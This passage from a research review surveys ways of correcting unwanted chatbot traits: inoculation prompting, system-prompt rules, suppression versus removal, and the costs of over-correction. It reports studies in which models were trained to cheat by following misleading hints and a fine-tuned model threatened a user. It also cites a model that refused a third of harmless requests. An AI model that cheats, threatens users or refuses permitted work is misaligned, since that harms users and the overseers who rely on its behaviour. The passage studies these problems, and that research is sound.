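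Developers can also reduce an unwanted trait through inoculation prompting, which means adding a prompt that describes the trait during training and removing it afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish". Once they removed the prompt, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the same way greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including one of insecure code, while the model still learned the narrow task.

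The persona selection model offers a way to understand why a model learns less from a behaviour when the training prompt asks for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clingy character would write a given reply 30% of the time and a calm one 1% of the time. Training on that reply multiplies the odds that the assistant is clingy rather than calm by 30. If the prompt asks for a clingy reply, the figures might be 60% and 50%, and the same reply multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The instruction accounts for the reply, so the model learns little about the assistant's own character.

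That account implies that the prompt must bring out the trait. Wichers and colleagues, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that prompts that elicited the trait more strongly gave better protection. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for bad behaviour often failed to produce it, possibly because the model refused. Grant and colleagues found that inoculation was much less effective than preventative steering at reducing a trait the model already had, so inoculation is mainly useful for preventing new traits.

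### Rules while the chatbot is in use

A system prompt is the fastest remedy because it requires no training. OpenAI used one to restrain a model that had already learned to mention goblins. Turn limits, like those on Bing Chat, and activation capping also leave the model's weights unchanged.

Such rules don't remove the tendency, and their effect can be small. In experiments by Li and colleagues, prompting the clean model for respectful text reduced toxicity on ToxiGen from 41.4 to 32.1 but made almost no difference on RealToxicityPrompts. Those were base models. Maiya and colleagues tested finished assistants and found that characters created by a system prompt often disappeared when a user told the model to stop role-playing. Neediness restrained by a system prompt might return in the same way.

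### Removal or suppression

Training may hide a habit without removing it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training made toxic text rarer when the model wrote without a prompt, but prompts could still elicit it. A strict test would measure how much retraining it takes to bring the habit back. If a corrected model relearns the habit much faster than a model that never had it, the correction only suppressed it.

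Several findings suggest that correction suppresses inherited patterns rather than removes them. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarises work by Lee and colleagues, who found that DPO left a model's toxic vectors in place and made many small changes that bypassed them. In OLMo 3, DPO weakened the evil and sycophancy vectors but didn't eliminate their effect. Tan and colleagues could still bring out inoculated traits with other system prompts, and Gemma's outbursts returned in distressed conversations.

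Unrelated training can also reverse a correction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, GPT-4o mini threatened to kill a user for voting. The researchers hadn't seen such replies before the fine-tuning. The model is unlikely to have learned to make such threats from a general instruction dataset, so it had probably learned this earlier.

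There is also evidence that some corrections are harder to undo. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught models to cheat by following hints that pointed to wrong answers, then compared ways of stopping them. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning often left the habit easy to revive. Their method, PEARL, uses reinforcement learning that starts partway through bad replies as well as from the beginning, so the model practises recovering from a mistake it has already begun.

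PEARL cut the cheating rate of a 20-billion-parameter model from 70.3% to 2.0%, below the 26.1% it had before it was trained to cheat. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut the rate to 5.9%. In most settings, PEARL's correction also lasted best when the researchers trained the model on the bad examples again. In a smaller Qwen model with the same habit, SFT's correction was more durable under heavy retraining. These habits may be easier to remove than habits a model absorbs throughout pretraining, because the researchers planted them by fine-tuning.

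The studies that come closest to the strict test concern medical knowledge. In *DETER* (2026), a model that had unlearned medicine after pretraining relearned it quickly. A model whose medical knowledge was suppressed during pretraining relearned it much more slowly, even more slowly than a model pretrained without the medical text. If chatbot habits behave similarly, correcting them after pretraining would usually leave traces that could be revived. Retraining on the texts responsible may be an exception. In *IF-GUIDE* (2025), penalising toxic tokens worked during further training as well as in pretraining. It cut the probability of toxic output to between a quarter and an eighth, but the reported figures don't show how easily the toxicity would return.

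For most users, suppressing a habit well has much the same effect as removing it. The difference matters more for models with downloadable weights, which anyone can fine-tune, and in long conversations that resemble the text where the habit originated.

### The costs of over-correction

A correction can appear successful because the model has lost the ability to do the task. He et al. tried an unlearning method that trains a model to make bad examples less probable. The small Qwen model then followed the misleading hints only 0.6% of the time, the lowest rate of any method. But its accuracy on questions with hints fell to 0.7%, compared with 48.1% after PEARL.

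Corrections can also remove harmless habits. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil answers written entirely in capitals. Without protection, the model wrote 99.4% of its letters in capitals on test questions. At the strengths used in the main comparison, preventative steering and inoculation reduced this to 50.8% and 54.8%, although neither was aimed at capitals. A defence against clinginess could therefore also make a chatbot less warm.

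Evasiveness is easier to measure than blandness. Minder and colleagues found that a model from the *Safety Pretraining* project refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice the rate of their own small models. When they used their own post-training on the same base model instead, the refusal rate fell to 17.3%, but jailbreaks succeeded more often.

A chatbot can refuse without sounding flat. Asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model in the study by Maiya and colleagues answered only, "I can't help with that." After character training, the sarcastic and loving versions also declined, but the sarcastic one joked that the user must want to be the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the loving one gently suggested healthier approaches.
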